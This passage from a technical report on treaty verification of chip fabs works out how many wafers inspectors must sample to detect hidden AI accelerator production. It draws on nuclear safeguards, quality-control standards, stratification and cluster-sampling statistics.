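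*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applies the same formula to a search for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. When the sampling fraction is small, only the product of that fraction and the test's sensitivity matters. A test that recognises 90 percent of warheads, used on 10 percent of the satellites, is as good as a perfect test on 9 percent of them. Either gives about a 37 percent chance of finding at least one of five warheads. The data-centre scheme also has a sensitivity below 100 percent, because chips record evidence of a training run only at random moments. A chip has about a 95 percent chance of recording some within a month, which is why the scheme's sampling fraction is 0.77 percent rather than the 0.73 percent that the 2.3/d rule gives for 314 chips.

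Inspectors can therefore use a less accurate test if they check more wafers. A quick test with q = 0.8 needs only a quarter more wafers than a perfect one, so if it costs half as much per wafer, it is cheaper overall. Huber's formula assumes that a second, more careful inspection rules out every false alarm.

The trade works only if each false wafer has its own independent 80 percent chance of being recognised, which may not be the case. Krieger and colleagues describe instruments for checking spent nuclear fuel whose sensitivity is effectively one or zero. A simple viewer recognises a false assembly only if all its fuel pins are missing, while a better camera recognises it once 30 percent are gone. The result is the same for every assembly that the cheat altered in the same way.

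A chip test could fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the operator has disguised all 250 wafers in a way that the laboratory never detects. Testing 17,868 wafers would then give a 78 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent, and no sample could raise it above 80 percent. Before relying on a value for q, the inspectorate should have a separate team prepare disguised wafers and check whether the laboratory recognises them.

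### What a clean sample proves

Suppose inspectors test 14,294 wafers with a perfect test and find every one as declared. If the list had contained 250 or more false wafers, the chance of this result would have been 5 percent at most. Inspectors can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the list has fewer than 250. The same sample also supports a tighter limit with less confidence, or a looser one with more:

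| Confidence | False wafers on the list | Accelerators they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | fewer than 58 | 2,320 |
| 90 percent | fewer than 193 | 7,720 |
| 95 percent | fewer than 250 | 10,000 |
| 99 percent | fewer than 385 | 15,400 |

If the test detects only 80 percent of false wafers, the 95 percent limit from the same sample rises to 313 wafers. Drug-safety specialists use a quick version of this calculation, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3. If none of n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper 95 percent limit on its frequency is about 3/n. For the fab's sample of 14,294 wafers, the rule gives a limit of 3/14,294 of the list, or 252 wafers.

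A clean sample never proves that the whole list is free of false wafers. The IPPC standard warns inspectors that a plan that accepts no infested plants in the sample may still let through a shipment with a few. If the list contained only one false wafer, inspectors would have to test 95 percent of the list, or 1,140,000 wafers, to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Veterinary authorities have the same difficulty when they want to declare a herd free of a disease. Absolute proof would require a perfect test and the testing of every animal, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, and neither is possible.

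In the IPPC standard, 95 percent confidence means that inspection will catch 95 of every 100 shipments that break the rules by at least the specified amount. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of the shipments that pass are clean, because that share also depends on how many exporters cheat. Suppose the same sampling plan is used for 1,000 yearly inspections of fabs like the illustrative one, with no false alarms. If 100 of the fabs each hide 250 wafers, 5 of them escape and 905 fabs pass in all, so about one in 180 of those that pass is cheating. If 900 of the fabs each hide 250 wafers, 45 escape and 145 pass, so nearly a third of those that pass are cheating.

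Governments thus have to combine a clean result with whatever else they know about the operator. For the satellites, Huber made the neutral assumption that every possible number of warheads was equally likely before the inspection. After a clean search of a tenth of the satellites, he could be only 43 percent sure that there were no more than five warheads. He considers this weak reassurance, but argues that a 37 percent risk of exposure might still deter a state from deploying five. That would depend on the penalty, and the other parties would have to accept deterrence even though the inspection had told them little.

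## Why a fab's existing quality-control sampling is not enough

Chipmakers sample their output all the time, but they do it to learn how well they make chips, and a hidden accelerator may be perfectly well made. The published standards they follow also tolerate far more bad items than a treaty could, and they let a supplier with a good record do less testing. Inspectors could borrow some of the chipmakers' methods, laboratories and records, but they would still need their own samples, even if an operator who has to give up 14,294 wafers a year objects that the fab already samples its output.

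### What chipmakers and their customers test

During production, a fab measures some of its wafers after many of the steps, and engineers watch the results for drift, which is called statistical process control. Before a new chip goes on sale, the manufacturer also has to qualify it by exposing a sample of finished chips to heat, damp and high voltage to see whether any fail. For cars, the usual standard is AEC-Q100, from the Automotive Electronics Council. For most other chips, it is JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025), the current edition of a standard that covers new products, product families and changed processes.

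Qualification is weak evidence about the chips that a fab makes afterwards. Lilani, Yarbrough and colleagues, who compared AEC-Q100 with US military rules for a NASA workshop, point out that a manufacturer qualifies a chip only once and then relies on process control. A customer who wants more assurance can use acceptance sampling, which means testing a sample from each delivery and rejecting the delivery if too many items fail. ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), contains the international rules for pass-or-fail tests, and ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 is the American counterpart. A companion series, ISO 3951, covers tests that produce a measurement.

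ISO 2859-1 starts from the acceptance quality limit (AQL), which ISO describes as the highest average percentage of defective items that the parties consider acceptable. The AQL applies to a long series of deliveries and doesn't guarantee the quality of any single one. If quality gets worse, the customer switches to tightened inspection, which deliveries are less likely to pass, and may eventually stop accepting deliveries based on samples. If quality stays good, the customer can switch to smaller samples or accept some deliveries untested.

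### Reading an acceptance plan

Any such plan may reject a good delivery, which statisticians call the producer's risk, or accept a bad one, which they call the consumer's risk. FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, which the UN's food agency wrote for the food trade, gives usual limits of 5 percent for the producer's risk and 10 percent for the consumer's risk. For treaty inspectors, the producer's risk corresponds to the chance of a false alarm, and the consumer's risk to the chance of failing to detect cheating.

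One of the ISO 2859-1 plans that FAO lists has an AQL of 1.5 percent. The customer tests 50 items and accepts the delivery if no more than two fail. The plan's operating characteristic curve shows the chance of acceptance for each percentage of bad items in the delivery. The chance is 96 percent when 1.5 percent of the items are bad, 81 percent when 3 percent are bad, 54 percent when 5 percent are bad, 31 percent when 7 percent are bad and 10 percent when 10.3 percent are bad. The last figure, 10.3 percent, is the plan's lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), the percentage of bad items at which it accepts only one delivery in ten.

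A treaty inspector needs to know how the sampling plan performs at very low rates of false wafers, which industry has no reason to examine. In the illustrative fab, only about 0.02 percent of wafers are false, and at that rate the plan would reject fewer than one delivery in five million. A sample of 50 would rarely contain even one false wafer, and the plan would reject the delivery only if the sample contained at least three.

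### What 231 clean chips prove

The qualification standards are stricter because they allow no failures. According to Lilani and colleagues, a chip passes the main stress tests of AEC-Q100 if all 231 sampled units, 77 from each of three lots, survive. The 2009 edition of JEDEC's standard set the same requirement for its principal life test, which runs the chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more.

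If 1 percent of all the chips were bad, the chance that 231 of them would all pass is

0.99^231 ≈ 0.098

This is just under 10 percent, so a manufacturer with 231 clean units can state with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent are bad. The same 2.3 appears here as in the earlier rule for 90 percent detection. With no failures allowed, JEDEC's formula for the smallest sample is

n ≥ 2.303 × (1/LTPD − 0.5)

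For an LTPD of 0.01 this gives 229.1, or 230 units after rounding up. Splitting them equally over three lots takes 77 from each.

Other rules require smaller samples. *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023) compares the JEDEC test with the US military's, which needs only 45 parts to show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent are bad. JEDEC also let manufacturers use a third of the normal sample for a unique and expensive component, which could describe an AI accelerator. The table shows how many false wafers the illustrative fab could still be hiding after each test, if we generously assume that every unit tested was a wafer drawn at random from the year's list.

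| Plan | Clean units | Limit at 90 percent confidence | False wafers below that limit | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military life test | 45 | 5 percent | up to 60,000 | 2.4 million |
| JEDEC, reduced sample | 77 | 2.9 percent | up to 35,000 | 1.4 million |
| AEC-Q100 and JEDEC | 231 | 1 percent | up to 12,000 | 480,000 |
| Treaty goal | 11,002 | 0.02 percent | fewer than 250 | 10,000 |

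The fab's false share is 208 parts per million, 48 times smaller than the 1 percent that qualification can rule out. If exactly 250 wafers were false, a random sample of 231 would have less than a 5 percent chance of including any of them. Lilani and colleagues note that the AEC-Q100 sample is neither sufficient nor intended for judging defect rates in parts per million.

The real test would do worse than this, because it samples chips, not wafers. With 40 good dies per wafer, 77 chips can come from two wafers. That doesn't matter much for reliability, since each die can have its own flaws. But chips from the same wafer count as only one sample of what the fab was making, so 231 chips may represent only six wafers. Even if somebody picked those six at random, the chance that one of them was false would be about one in 800.

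The stress tests also check only whether a chip survives, not what kind of chip it is, so a well-made accelerator declared as a phone processor would pass. An electrical test against the phone processor's data sheet would expose it at once, but the operator runs that test and reports the result.

### How the standards depend on good faith

ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by variables* (2011) says that its AQL plans suit the release of goods between two parties but should not be used in audits to verify a declared quality, because they balance the risks for a different purpose. A treaty inspection is an audit of this kind. A larger sample would not be enough to adapt the plans, because they also rely on assumptions that a cheating supplier would violate.

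Quality-control sampling plans assume that bad items arise by accident. ISO intends its scheme for a continuing series of deliveries from one producer and one production process, and inspectors using it judge each delivery by estimating the percentage of bad items in that process. This is sensible when a machine drifts out of adjustment, because the machine will probably damage many wafers in a similar way, so the wafers that the customer tests are informative about the rest. But an operator who mislabels ten lots leaves the other 47,990 unchanged, so inspectors could learn everything about the process from those lots without detecting the cheating. The operator can also choose where to put the false wafers so that a given plan is likely to miss them.

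Plans based on measurements depend even more on this assumption. ISO offers a plan for checking a declared defect rate of 0.01 percent with a sample of 132 items. If the true rate is 13.6 times higher, the plan has a 90 percent chance of contradicting the declaration. A pass-or-fail plan would need about 1,700 items for the same chance. The measurement plan needs fewer because it assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve, so the average and spread of 132 items are enough to estimate how many others lie beyond the limit. But false wafers don't belong to the true wafers' curve, so measuring true wafers gives no evidence that false ones exist. ISO also requires that the supplier not deliberately misstate the declared rate, but an inspector would be trying to find out whether the supplier had done so.

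Industry also assumes that the supplier wants to find bad items, or can be made to want it. According to ISO's final draft of the 2026 edition, its scheme is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to maintain quality. A supplier whose deliveries keep failing loses money, so it has reason to fix the process. The operator of a secret programme would respond to the same pressure by hiding the false wafers better. The standards literature uses the word "adversarial" in a milder sense. FAO applies it to cases where the producer and the customer both test the same goods, and is concerned with fairness to the producer, whose goods have up to a 25 percent chance of passing the first test and then failing an identical second one. One of its remedies is for the customer to rely on the producer's tests, which a treaty inspector cannot do.

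The most dangerous assumption in quality-control sampling is that a good record justifies lighter inspection. The new edition of ISO 2859-1 adds rules for skip-lot inspection, under which the customer accepts some deliveries without testing them. According to ISO's final draft, a supplier with suitable quality controls can qualify after ten good deliveries in a row, and the customer then tests a random two out of every five. If a treaty applied this rule to fab lots, the record would be easy to earn, since the illustrative fab starts ten lots in less than two hours. If inspectors planned for a 95 percent chance of catching 250 false wafers scattered over many lots and then skipped three lots in five, they would test about 5,700 wafers a year instead of 14,294, and their chance of catching any of the false wafers would fall to 70 percent.

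ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022) extends the idea to audits. The auditor chooses a low, middle or high level of trust, largely from past results, and takes a smaller sample when trust is higher. This saves a company money if its bookkeeping is sound and changes slowly. A state, however, can decide overnight to cheat, and it might behave honestly for three years to get smaller samples in the fourth. Inspectors can reasonably consider a good record when they interpret a clean result, but if they also use it to shrink the sample, an operator who is about to start cheating is less likely to be caught.

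The standards give suppliers a good deal of control over what gets tested. JEDEC's 2009 edition let a manufacturer qualify a new design in an established family with chips from a single lot, use existing data from similar products, and discount a failure whose cause was unrelated to the test. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2021) lets the manufacturer vary the sample size to reduce costs. These allowances are reasonable when the manufacturer will have to pay for any bad chips it ships. But a cheating operator could use them to supply only lots that match its declarations and to dismiss any failure as unrelated to the test.

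Acceptance sampling also allows a supplier to resubmit a rejected delivery, normally after sorting or reworking it. A delivery with 5 percent bad items has a 54 percent chance of passing the 50-item plan on the first attempt, and a 90 percent chance of passing within three attempts if the supplier resubmits it unchanged. A customer is content if the supplier removes the bad items before trying again, but an operator who withdraws a suspect lot removes the evidence. The operator must therefore not be allowed to withdraw a lot once inspectors have selected it.

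### What inspectors can keep

The sampling plans in ISO 2859-2 avoid these assumptions. They are for deliveries that the customer judges in isolation, with no switching rules and no credit for past performance. ISO indexes them by limiting quality, a bad level that should rarely pass. The chance that it does pass, called the consumer's risk, is usually below 10 percent. Inspectors could treat the fab's whole yearly list as one isolated delivery and set the limiting quality at 250 wafers in 1,200,000. They would then need to test the 11,002 wafers already calculated for 90 percent detection. They should not treat each 25-wafer lot as a separate delivery, because they would have to test 23 of the 25 wafers to have a 90 percent chance of finding a single false one.

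Industry also uses zero-acceptance plans like the IAEA's. ISO 28593 is one system of such plans, but inspectors should not copy its sample sizes, because ISO sets them to limit the long-run average share of bad items that reaches customers. A second system, ISO 28594, is not intended for tests that destroy the item. In its standards for checking declared quality, ISO advises reading a clean sample as "we have not, in this limited sample, found strong evidence of nonconformance". An inspectorate could use nearly the same sentence in its reports.

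The chip industry's people and laboratories would be harder to replace than its sampling tables. Chen lists construction analysis among the product tests in JEDEC's guidelines for qualifying a fab process. In this test, engineers take a chip apart to see how the fab built it. Inspectors need much the same skill to tell an accelerator from a phone processor. They could recruit people who have done this work, provided those people no longer depend on the fab's operator for their living.

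Existing records are useful too, although the operator wrote most of them. Under AEC-Q100, as Lilani and colleagues describe it, the supplier has to provide stress-test data and a certificate of the chip's design and construction. If a customer has a copy, inspectors can compare it with the fab's version. Electrical test results may be more revealing. If the operator declared phone processors but made accelerators, every die would fail the phone processor's test, so the operator would have to skip the test, run a different one or invent the results. Inspectors who find gaps or oddly uniform results in the test data can take wafers from those lots in addition to the random sample.

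## Listing the output and dividing it by product, process and tools

Testing more of the listed wafers cannot reveal one that the operator left off the list, so inspectors need evidence from another source that the list is complete. They can then divide the list into groups of similar wafers, called strata, and concentrate their tests on the strata that could contain an accelerator.

### Counting what the list might omit

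Every blank wafer that enters production either leaves as a finished wafer, becomes scrap or is still on the floor when the year ends. This gives inspectors a balance to check:

wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers on the floor

Suppose the illustrative fab starts 1,200,000 wafers, scraps 24,000 and ends the year with 5,000 more on the floor than it began with. The count at the gate should then be 1,171,000. If it is 1,170,750, 250 wafers have left by another route. Only exact counts can reveal a gap that small. A fab's tracking system can supply them, but the operator owns it, so inspectors need a separate source for each number.

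They can check the number of starts with the companies that sell blank wafers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers, along with EUV machines, among the supplies that governments could restrict. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international register of components critical for making advanced chips, and a registry of what fabs produce and sell. Suppliers' records would not include blanks that the operator bought before the treaty, or old test wafers that it polished and reused. The 250 blanks fit into ten boxes of 25, so this check is better at exposing a large secret programme than one of this size.

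The missile treaty that Scher and colleagues cite is a precedent for the gate count. It kept inspectors out of the plants and the trucks and let them check only what left. A chipmaker worried about trade secrets might accept a similar arrangement, since inspectors can count wafers at an exit without seeing how the fab makes them. Inspectors would have to watch every exit, including those for staff, rubbish and machines going out for repair.

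Machine logs are harder to falsify consistently. If an accelerator wafer passes through lithography machines 60 times, 250 hidden wafers leave 15,000 entries on those machines, and many more on the machines for etching and cleaning. The operator would have to delete every entry, and inspectors would still catch the operator if they had put their own counters on the lithography machines.

Inspectors can also look at memory purchases further down the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. If each hidden accelerator needs five stacks, somebody has to buy 50,000 stacks for 10,000 accelerators. A state with its own memory factory could get round this check.

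### Wafers that are easy to lose

Even an honest fab has wafers that are hard to classify on a production list, and a dishonest operator could use any of them to hide what it made.

Engineers sometimes split a lot to try different settings on some of its wafers, and they merge small lots that are following the same route. If the list records only lots, a wafer can be left off when its lot splits or appear twice after a merger. The treaty should therefore require a list of individual wafers, each under the number engraved on it at the start, with the lot as a detail that may change. The number alone is weak protection, because an operator could engrave the same one on two wafers, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers on chips do not withstand a determined cheat. Inspectors can look for duplicates by reading every number with a camera at the exits.

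A fab also runs many wafers that it never intends to sell. Test wafers check the machines, and engineering wafers carry trial versions of new products or processes. A wafer labelled as an experiment can hold 40 working accelerators, so both kinds belong on the list, even though an operator would naturally leave them out of a report on output.

The operator could also pass off accelerator wafers as scrap. With 24,000 scrapped wafers a year, hiding 250 accelerator wafers among them would add only about 1 percent to the total. To prevent this, the operator should have to keep every scrapped wafer until inspectors have counted it and had a chance to select it for testing. At the usual sampling fraction, inspectors would test 286 of the 24,000. They can count broken wafers by weight, since a whole wafer weighs about 128 grams.

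Rework makes the machine logs harder to interpret. When a pattern prints badly, the fab can strip off the light-sensitive coating and print it again, so a wafer may go through lithography more often than its recipe requires. At 60 passes per wafer, the illustrative fab makes 72 million passes a year. If 1 percent of these are repeats, the 15,000 passes from hidden wafers would add only 2 percent to the 720,000 repeats. Inspectors could easily miss that increase in the totals, so the logs have to link each pass to a numbered wafer.

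About 300,000 wafers are unfinished at any moment, and one that starts in November leaves the line in the following year. Unless the treaty specifies which event puts a wafer on a year's list, an operator could omit such wafers from both years. Listing each wafer in the year it leaves the line, as product or scrap, is a sensible rule. Inspectors still have to count the floor stock at the turn of the year, and an error of less than 0.1 percent in that count could hide all 250 wafers.

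Finally, it may be unclear where the fab ends. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, describes two SMIC fabs that are joined by an overhead track but that US export rules treat as separate plants. One makes advanced chips and is under restrictions, while the other can import advanced machines because it officially runs only older processes. If a treaty also treated them separately, a wafer could start in one building, cross the track and leave from the other. Nuclear inspectors face a similar trick, which the IAEA calls borrowing, where one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The agency counters this by inspecting both plants at about the same time, or by arriving at random and at short notice. For connected fabs, it would be simpler to treat the buildings as one facility with one list and one balance.

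### Where to take the sample

Inspectors could take wafers just before shipment, after the last metal layer or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, partway through processing. Taking them early leaves more time to react, and the operator loses less machine time on each wafer. But if a false wafer becomes recognisable only halfway through its three months of processing, one taken from the floor at a random time has a 50 percent chance of being recognisable. Inspectors then need 28,588 wafers a year for 95 percent detection, twice the usual number. The operator can also wait until the inspectors have gone and, in week eight, add an accelerator's wiring to a lot that matched its declaration in week six.

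After the last metal layer, the circuit is complete and the operator can no longer turn the wafer into something else. The lot is still together, and the laboratory can examine every layer. However, the operator could swap the lot for another before it leaves the factory, so inspectors would have to follow it with seals or cameras. Wasil and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring of fabs and cite the seals that nuclear inspectors use to detect movement of material.

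The best place to draw the main sample is at the fab gate just before shipment, provided the operator has committed to the list before the draw. Inspectors count the output there, so every wafer they count can also be selected, and a lot can still be stopped during packaging. Inspectors should not wait until the wafers reach the packaging plant, because the plant cuts each wafer into dozens or hundreds of dies and the engraved number is lost.

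Inspectors should still visit the floor to look for unlisted wafers. They can choose storage positions at random, read the numbers of the wafers there, and check that the fab's records include them. Accountants use the same method to find unrecorded stock. If the operator spreads 250 unlisted wafers over the year, about 62 are on the floor at any moment. Reading 10,000 individual wafers out of the 300,000 gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of them, without destroying any. The method works only if inspectors can reach every place where wafers might be. They also need to look for repeated numbers, because an operator could give hidden wafers the numbers of listed ones.

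### Dividing the list into strata

If inspectors sample all strata at the same rate, dividing the list barely changes the number of tests. Ten strata of 120,000 wafers need 1,430 tests each, or 14,300 in total, which is six more than the undivided list needs because of rounding. Stratification saves tests only if inspectors have a good reason, independent of the operator's claims, to sample some strata at a lower rate.

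Grouping wafers by declared product is convenient for the laboratory, since technicians can compare every wafer in a stratum with the same reference. But the declared product is a bad reason for taking a smaller sample, because a cheating operator would falsify it. Suppose inspectors consider phone processors harmless and sample them at a quarter of the normal rate. If the operator labels all 250 false wafers as phone processors, the chance of detection falls from 95 percent to 53 percent.

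The process flow, the sequence of steps a wafer goes through, is a better basis because it limits what the wafer can become. A flow designed for simple car chips cannot print the fine features of a modern accelerator. Inspectors can check this by measuring features on the wafers, and they should rely on those measurements rather than the name of the process. Patel and colleagues describe how a process at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, escaped US export restrictions when the rules changed how feature size is calculated. The company also changed the name of the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19 without changing the process itself.

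Inspectors can also divide wafers by the machines they have passed through, which independent counters can record. A wafer that has never entered an EUV machine did not follow an accelerator recipe that needs EUV lithography, but it may have followed another accelerator recipe. SMIC, for example, makes accelerators for Huawei on a seven-nanometre-class process without EUV machines, which export controls deny to China. Different process flows also share many machines, and operators can move machines. Patel and colleagues warn that a company can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab, so inspectors would have to check the machine inventory repeatedly.

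Dividing the list can make the sample much smaller. Suppose inspectors establish from machine records and their own measurements that only 30 percent of the illustrative fab's output runs on a flow able to make the accelerator. The list to be sampled then shrinks to 360,000 wafers. An operator still needs 250 false wafers, so the sampling fraction stays at 1.19 percent, and the sample falls from 14,294 wafers to 4,289.

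This leaves 840,000 wafers untested, and the operator might try to run accelerators there by disguising the flow. Only the check on the flows could then catch this, so if that check would expose the disguise 80 percent of the time, the plan's overall chance of detection is 80 percent rather than 95. A light sample of these wafers reduces the risk. Testing 2,326 of them gives a 50 percent chance of finding at least one of 250 false wafers. Combined with an independent flow check that works 90 percent of the time, this leaves the operator a 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, chance of escape. The total is 6,615 wafers, still less than half the original sample.

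### Sizing the sample in each stratum

An operator could also spread the false wafers over several strata. The IAEA's statistics manual (1982) proves that if inspectors size each sample as if the whole goal quantity were in that stratum, they will have the same overall chance of detection however the operator splits it. They therefore don't need to be able to catch a small number in every stratum. For ten equal strata with 25 false wafers each, the fab would lose about 135,500 wafers a year to give inspectors a 95 percent chance of detection in every stratum.

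Let M be the goal quantity, β the accepted chance of a miss, and M₁, M₂ and so on the amounts hidden in each stratum. A sample designed to miss the full amount M with probability β will miss the smaller amount M₁ with probability β^(M₁/M). The operator escapes only if inspectors miss in every stratum, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add up to 1:

β^(M₁/M) × β^(M₂/M) × … = β^((M₁ + M₂ + …)/M) = β

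With β at 5 percent, an operator who hides 40 percent of the goal in one stratum has a 30 percent chance of avoiding detection there, but must still avoid detection of the other 60 percent in the other samples.

The manual tests this on the uranium fuel plant whose 12,000 feed items needed 470 tests. Those items make up one of seven strata. The goal is still to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms with 95 percent probability. The last three columns show how many kilograms a cheat takes from each stratum under three strategies.

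| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Items tested | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
| 2 | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 3 | 2,770 | 0.43 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| 5 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
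| Chance of a miss | | | | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

All three results are below 5 percent because inspectors round each sample up. Inspectors test about one item in 26 in the first stratum but only one in 923 in the third, because a cheat needs far fewer of the large items to reach the goal. The manual uses game theory to get nearly the same sample sizes, by minimising the cheat's best chance of escaping detection.

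In a fab, the counterpart of uranium per item is the computing power that a false wafer could supply. Suppose that 30 percent of the illustrative fab's output runs on the advanced flow and 40 percent on an older one. Each wafer from the older flow yields a quarter as much computing power. The remaining 30 percent of output cannot produce accelerators. A cheat using only the older flow would need 1,000 false wafers. Inspectors would test 1,436 of the older flow's 480,000 wafers and 4,289 from the advanced flow. The operator would then have at most a 5 percent chance of escaping detection, whether it used one flow or both.

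### When splitting the goal helps the cheat

The proof assumes that the risk of detection rises smoothly with the amount hidden. The enrichment plant in the paper by Bevill and colleagues shows that this is not quite true of whole items. The goal there is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and each cylinder of enriched uranium holds 60. A cheat who wants all 75 from the enriched uranium has to tamper with at least two cylinders, but taking 59.8 kilograms, about four-fifths of the goal, requires only one. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 cylinders, so they have an 8.8 percent chance of selecting that one. If the risk rose smoothly, that chance would be at least 12.6 percent. The cheat takes the remaining fifth from the depleted uranium, at a risk of 2.6 percent, which brings the overall chance of detection to 11.2 percent.

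The risk of detection also depends on how much is taken from each cylinder. The coarsest instrument flags a cylinder only if the reading is at least 45 percent below the declared amount, so a cheat may do better by taking a little from many cylinders than a lot from a few.

Splitting the goal was not the main reason the chance of detection was as low as 11.2 percent, since a cheat who kept to the natural uranium faced only a 13.2 percent chance. In the paper's plutonium example, inspectors had at least a 90.8 percent chance of detection in each of four strata, and the worst split reduced the chance to 84.6 percent. Krieger and colleagues found a smaller loss in a pond with two classes of spent fuel, each with a sample designed for 90 percent detection. A cheat who took 2 kilograms of plutonium from one class and 6 from the other faced an 88.1 percent chance. Seven more measurements in each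 class restored 90 percent for every split into whole kilograms, although a split of 4.5 and 3.5 kilograms gave 89.8 percent.

This matters less for a fab inspector, because each of the 250 false wafers supplies only 0.4 percent of the goal. If a clever split let the operator make one fewer false wafer, the chance of escape would rise from 5 percent to 5.06 percent. The problem would be more serious if inspectors sampled whole lots, since ten lots are enough for the goal, or if the treaty set a goal of only two wafers. It could also arise if the operator printed accelerators on only part of each wafer, which would make more wafers false but each one harder to recognise.

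Inspectors can look for such weak points by calculating the worst split before they settle the sample sizes. Bevill and colleagues did this for the enrichment plant by trying 810,000 combinations in 15 seconds. A faster method, which combines two strata, keeps only the cheat's best split for each total amount, and then adds the next stratum, gave the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds. Both methods try only a grid of possible amounts, so they can miss the worst split and make the plan look better than it is. In the plutonium example, the calculated chance of detection fell from 90.8 to 84.6 percent as the grid became finer. *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability* (Annadevula and Aghara, 2022) extends the calculation from single strata to a whole plant. A fab inspectorate could use the same approach, refining the grid until the calculated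 chance of detection stops falling and then adding tests in the strata that a cheat would exploit in the worst split.

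## Choosing how many lots, wafers per lot and dies per wafer

The sample sizes so far assume that inspectors pick each wafer separately from the year's list. But wafers travel in lots, and the easiest way to collect about 14,294 of them is to stop 572 lots a year and take every wafer in them. Taking one wafer from each of 14,294 lots uses up no more silicon, but inspectors have to open about 39 carriers a day instead of one or two. The extra work is worthwhile because it makes false wafers much easier to find. If the operator has filled ten lots with them, inspectors who take one wafer per lot have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 11 percent if they take whole lots.

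Statisticians call a group of items, such as a lot, a cluster. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* defines one-stage cluster sampling as picking clusters at random and testing every member. In two-stage sampling, researchers pick clusters and then pick members within them. Sampling a fab's output adds a third stage, because the laboratory takes apart only some of the dies on each wafer. Inspectors therefore have to choose how many lots to sample, how many wafers per lot and how many dies per wafer.

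### What a second wafer from the same lot adds

Since a lot normally holds one product, a second wafer from it mostly repeats what the first one showed.

The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a cluster are, as the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. It is 1 if all members of a cluster are identical, and about 0 if they are no more alike than members of different clusters. For something as rare as a false wafer, ρ is roughly the chance that a second wafer from a lot is false if the first one was. If the 250 false wafers fill ten lots, ρ is 1. If 50 lots hold five each, four of the other 24 wafers in a false wafer's lot are also false, so ρ is about 0.17. If 250 lots hold one each, ρ is practically zero.

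The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish and gives his approximation for clusters of equal size:

design effect ≈ 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of members tested in each cluster. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. With five wafers per lot and ρ = 1, the design effect is 5, so 14,295 wafers from 2,859 lots are equivalent to only 2,859 independent observations. Taking ten wafers per lot would raise the design effect to 10. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* warns that a design effect therefore applies only to the number tested per cluster that was used to calculate it.

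Even a small correlation matters when researchers take many members from each cluster. *Bayesian hierarchical mixture modelling to derive probabilistic iELISA thresholds for bovine brucellosis* describes a survey of dairy cattle for a bacterial disease. The researchers planned to estimate an infection rate of about 20 percent to within 5 percentage points, which would take about 250 independent animals. With 100 animals per herd and a ρ of only 0.09, the design effect was 9.9, so they planned to sample 2,473 animals from 25 herds. They collected 2,696 milk samples from 17 herds and considered the target exceeded. That may be fair for their main purpose of studying how the test's readings are distributed. But for estimating the infection rate, the same formula gives a design effect of about 15, which makes the larger sample equivalent to only about 180 independent animals.

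### The chance of missing every false lot

Suppose D lots each hold b false wafers. Inspectors draw a fraction f of all lots at random and take k of the 25 wafers from each. A lot with false wafers can escape in two ways. Inspectors may not draw it, which has probability 1 − f. Or they may draw it and happen to take only true wafers. There are C(25, k) ways to choose k wafers from the lot, and C(25 − b, k) of them include no false one, so this has probability f × C(25 − b, k)/C(25, k). Adding the two gives the chance that one such lot escapes:

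1 − f(1 − C(25 − b, k)/C(25, k))

The operator succeeds only if all D lots escape, so

P(miss) ≈ [1 − f(1 − C(25 − b, k)/C(25, k))]^D

Like the earlier formula for individual wafers, this slightly overstates the chance of a miss because it treats the lots as independent.

Suppose 50 lots contain five false wafers each, and inspectors test five wafers from each of 2,859 lots. The fraction of lots sampled, f, is 2,859/48,000, or 0.0596. Of the 53,130 ways to choose five wafers from a lot, 15,504 include no false ones, so inspectors who sample one of the 50 lots still miss the cheating 29 percent of the time. Each of these lots goes undetected with probability 1 − 0.0596 × 0.708, or 0.958. The probability that all 50 go undetected is 0.116, so the plan has an 88 percent chance of detecting the cheating.

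The table gives the chance of detection for four ways to allocate a sample of about 14,295 wafers, depending on how the operator has arranged the 250 false wafers.

| Wafers per lot | Lots opened | 10 lots, all 25 false | 50 lots, 5 false in each | 250 lots, 1 false in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,294 | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 7,147 | 80% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 2,859 | 46% | 88% | 95% |
| 25 | 572 | 11% | 45% | 95% |

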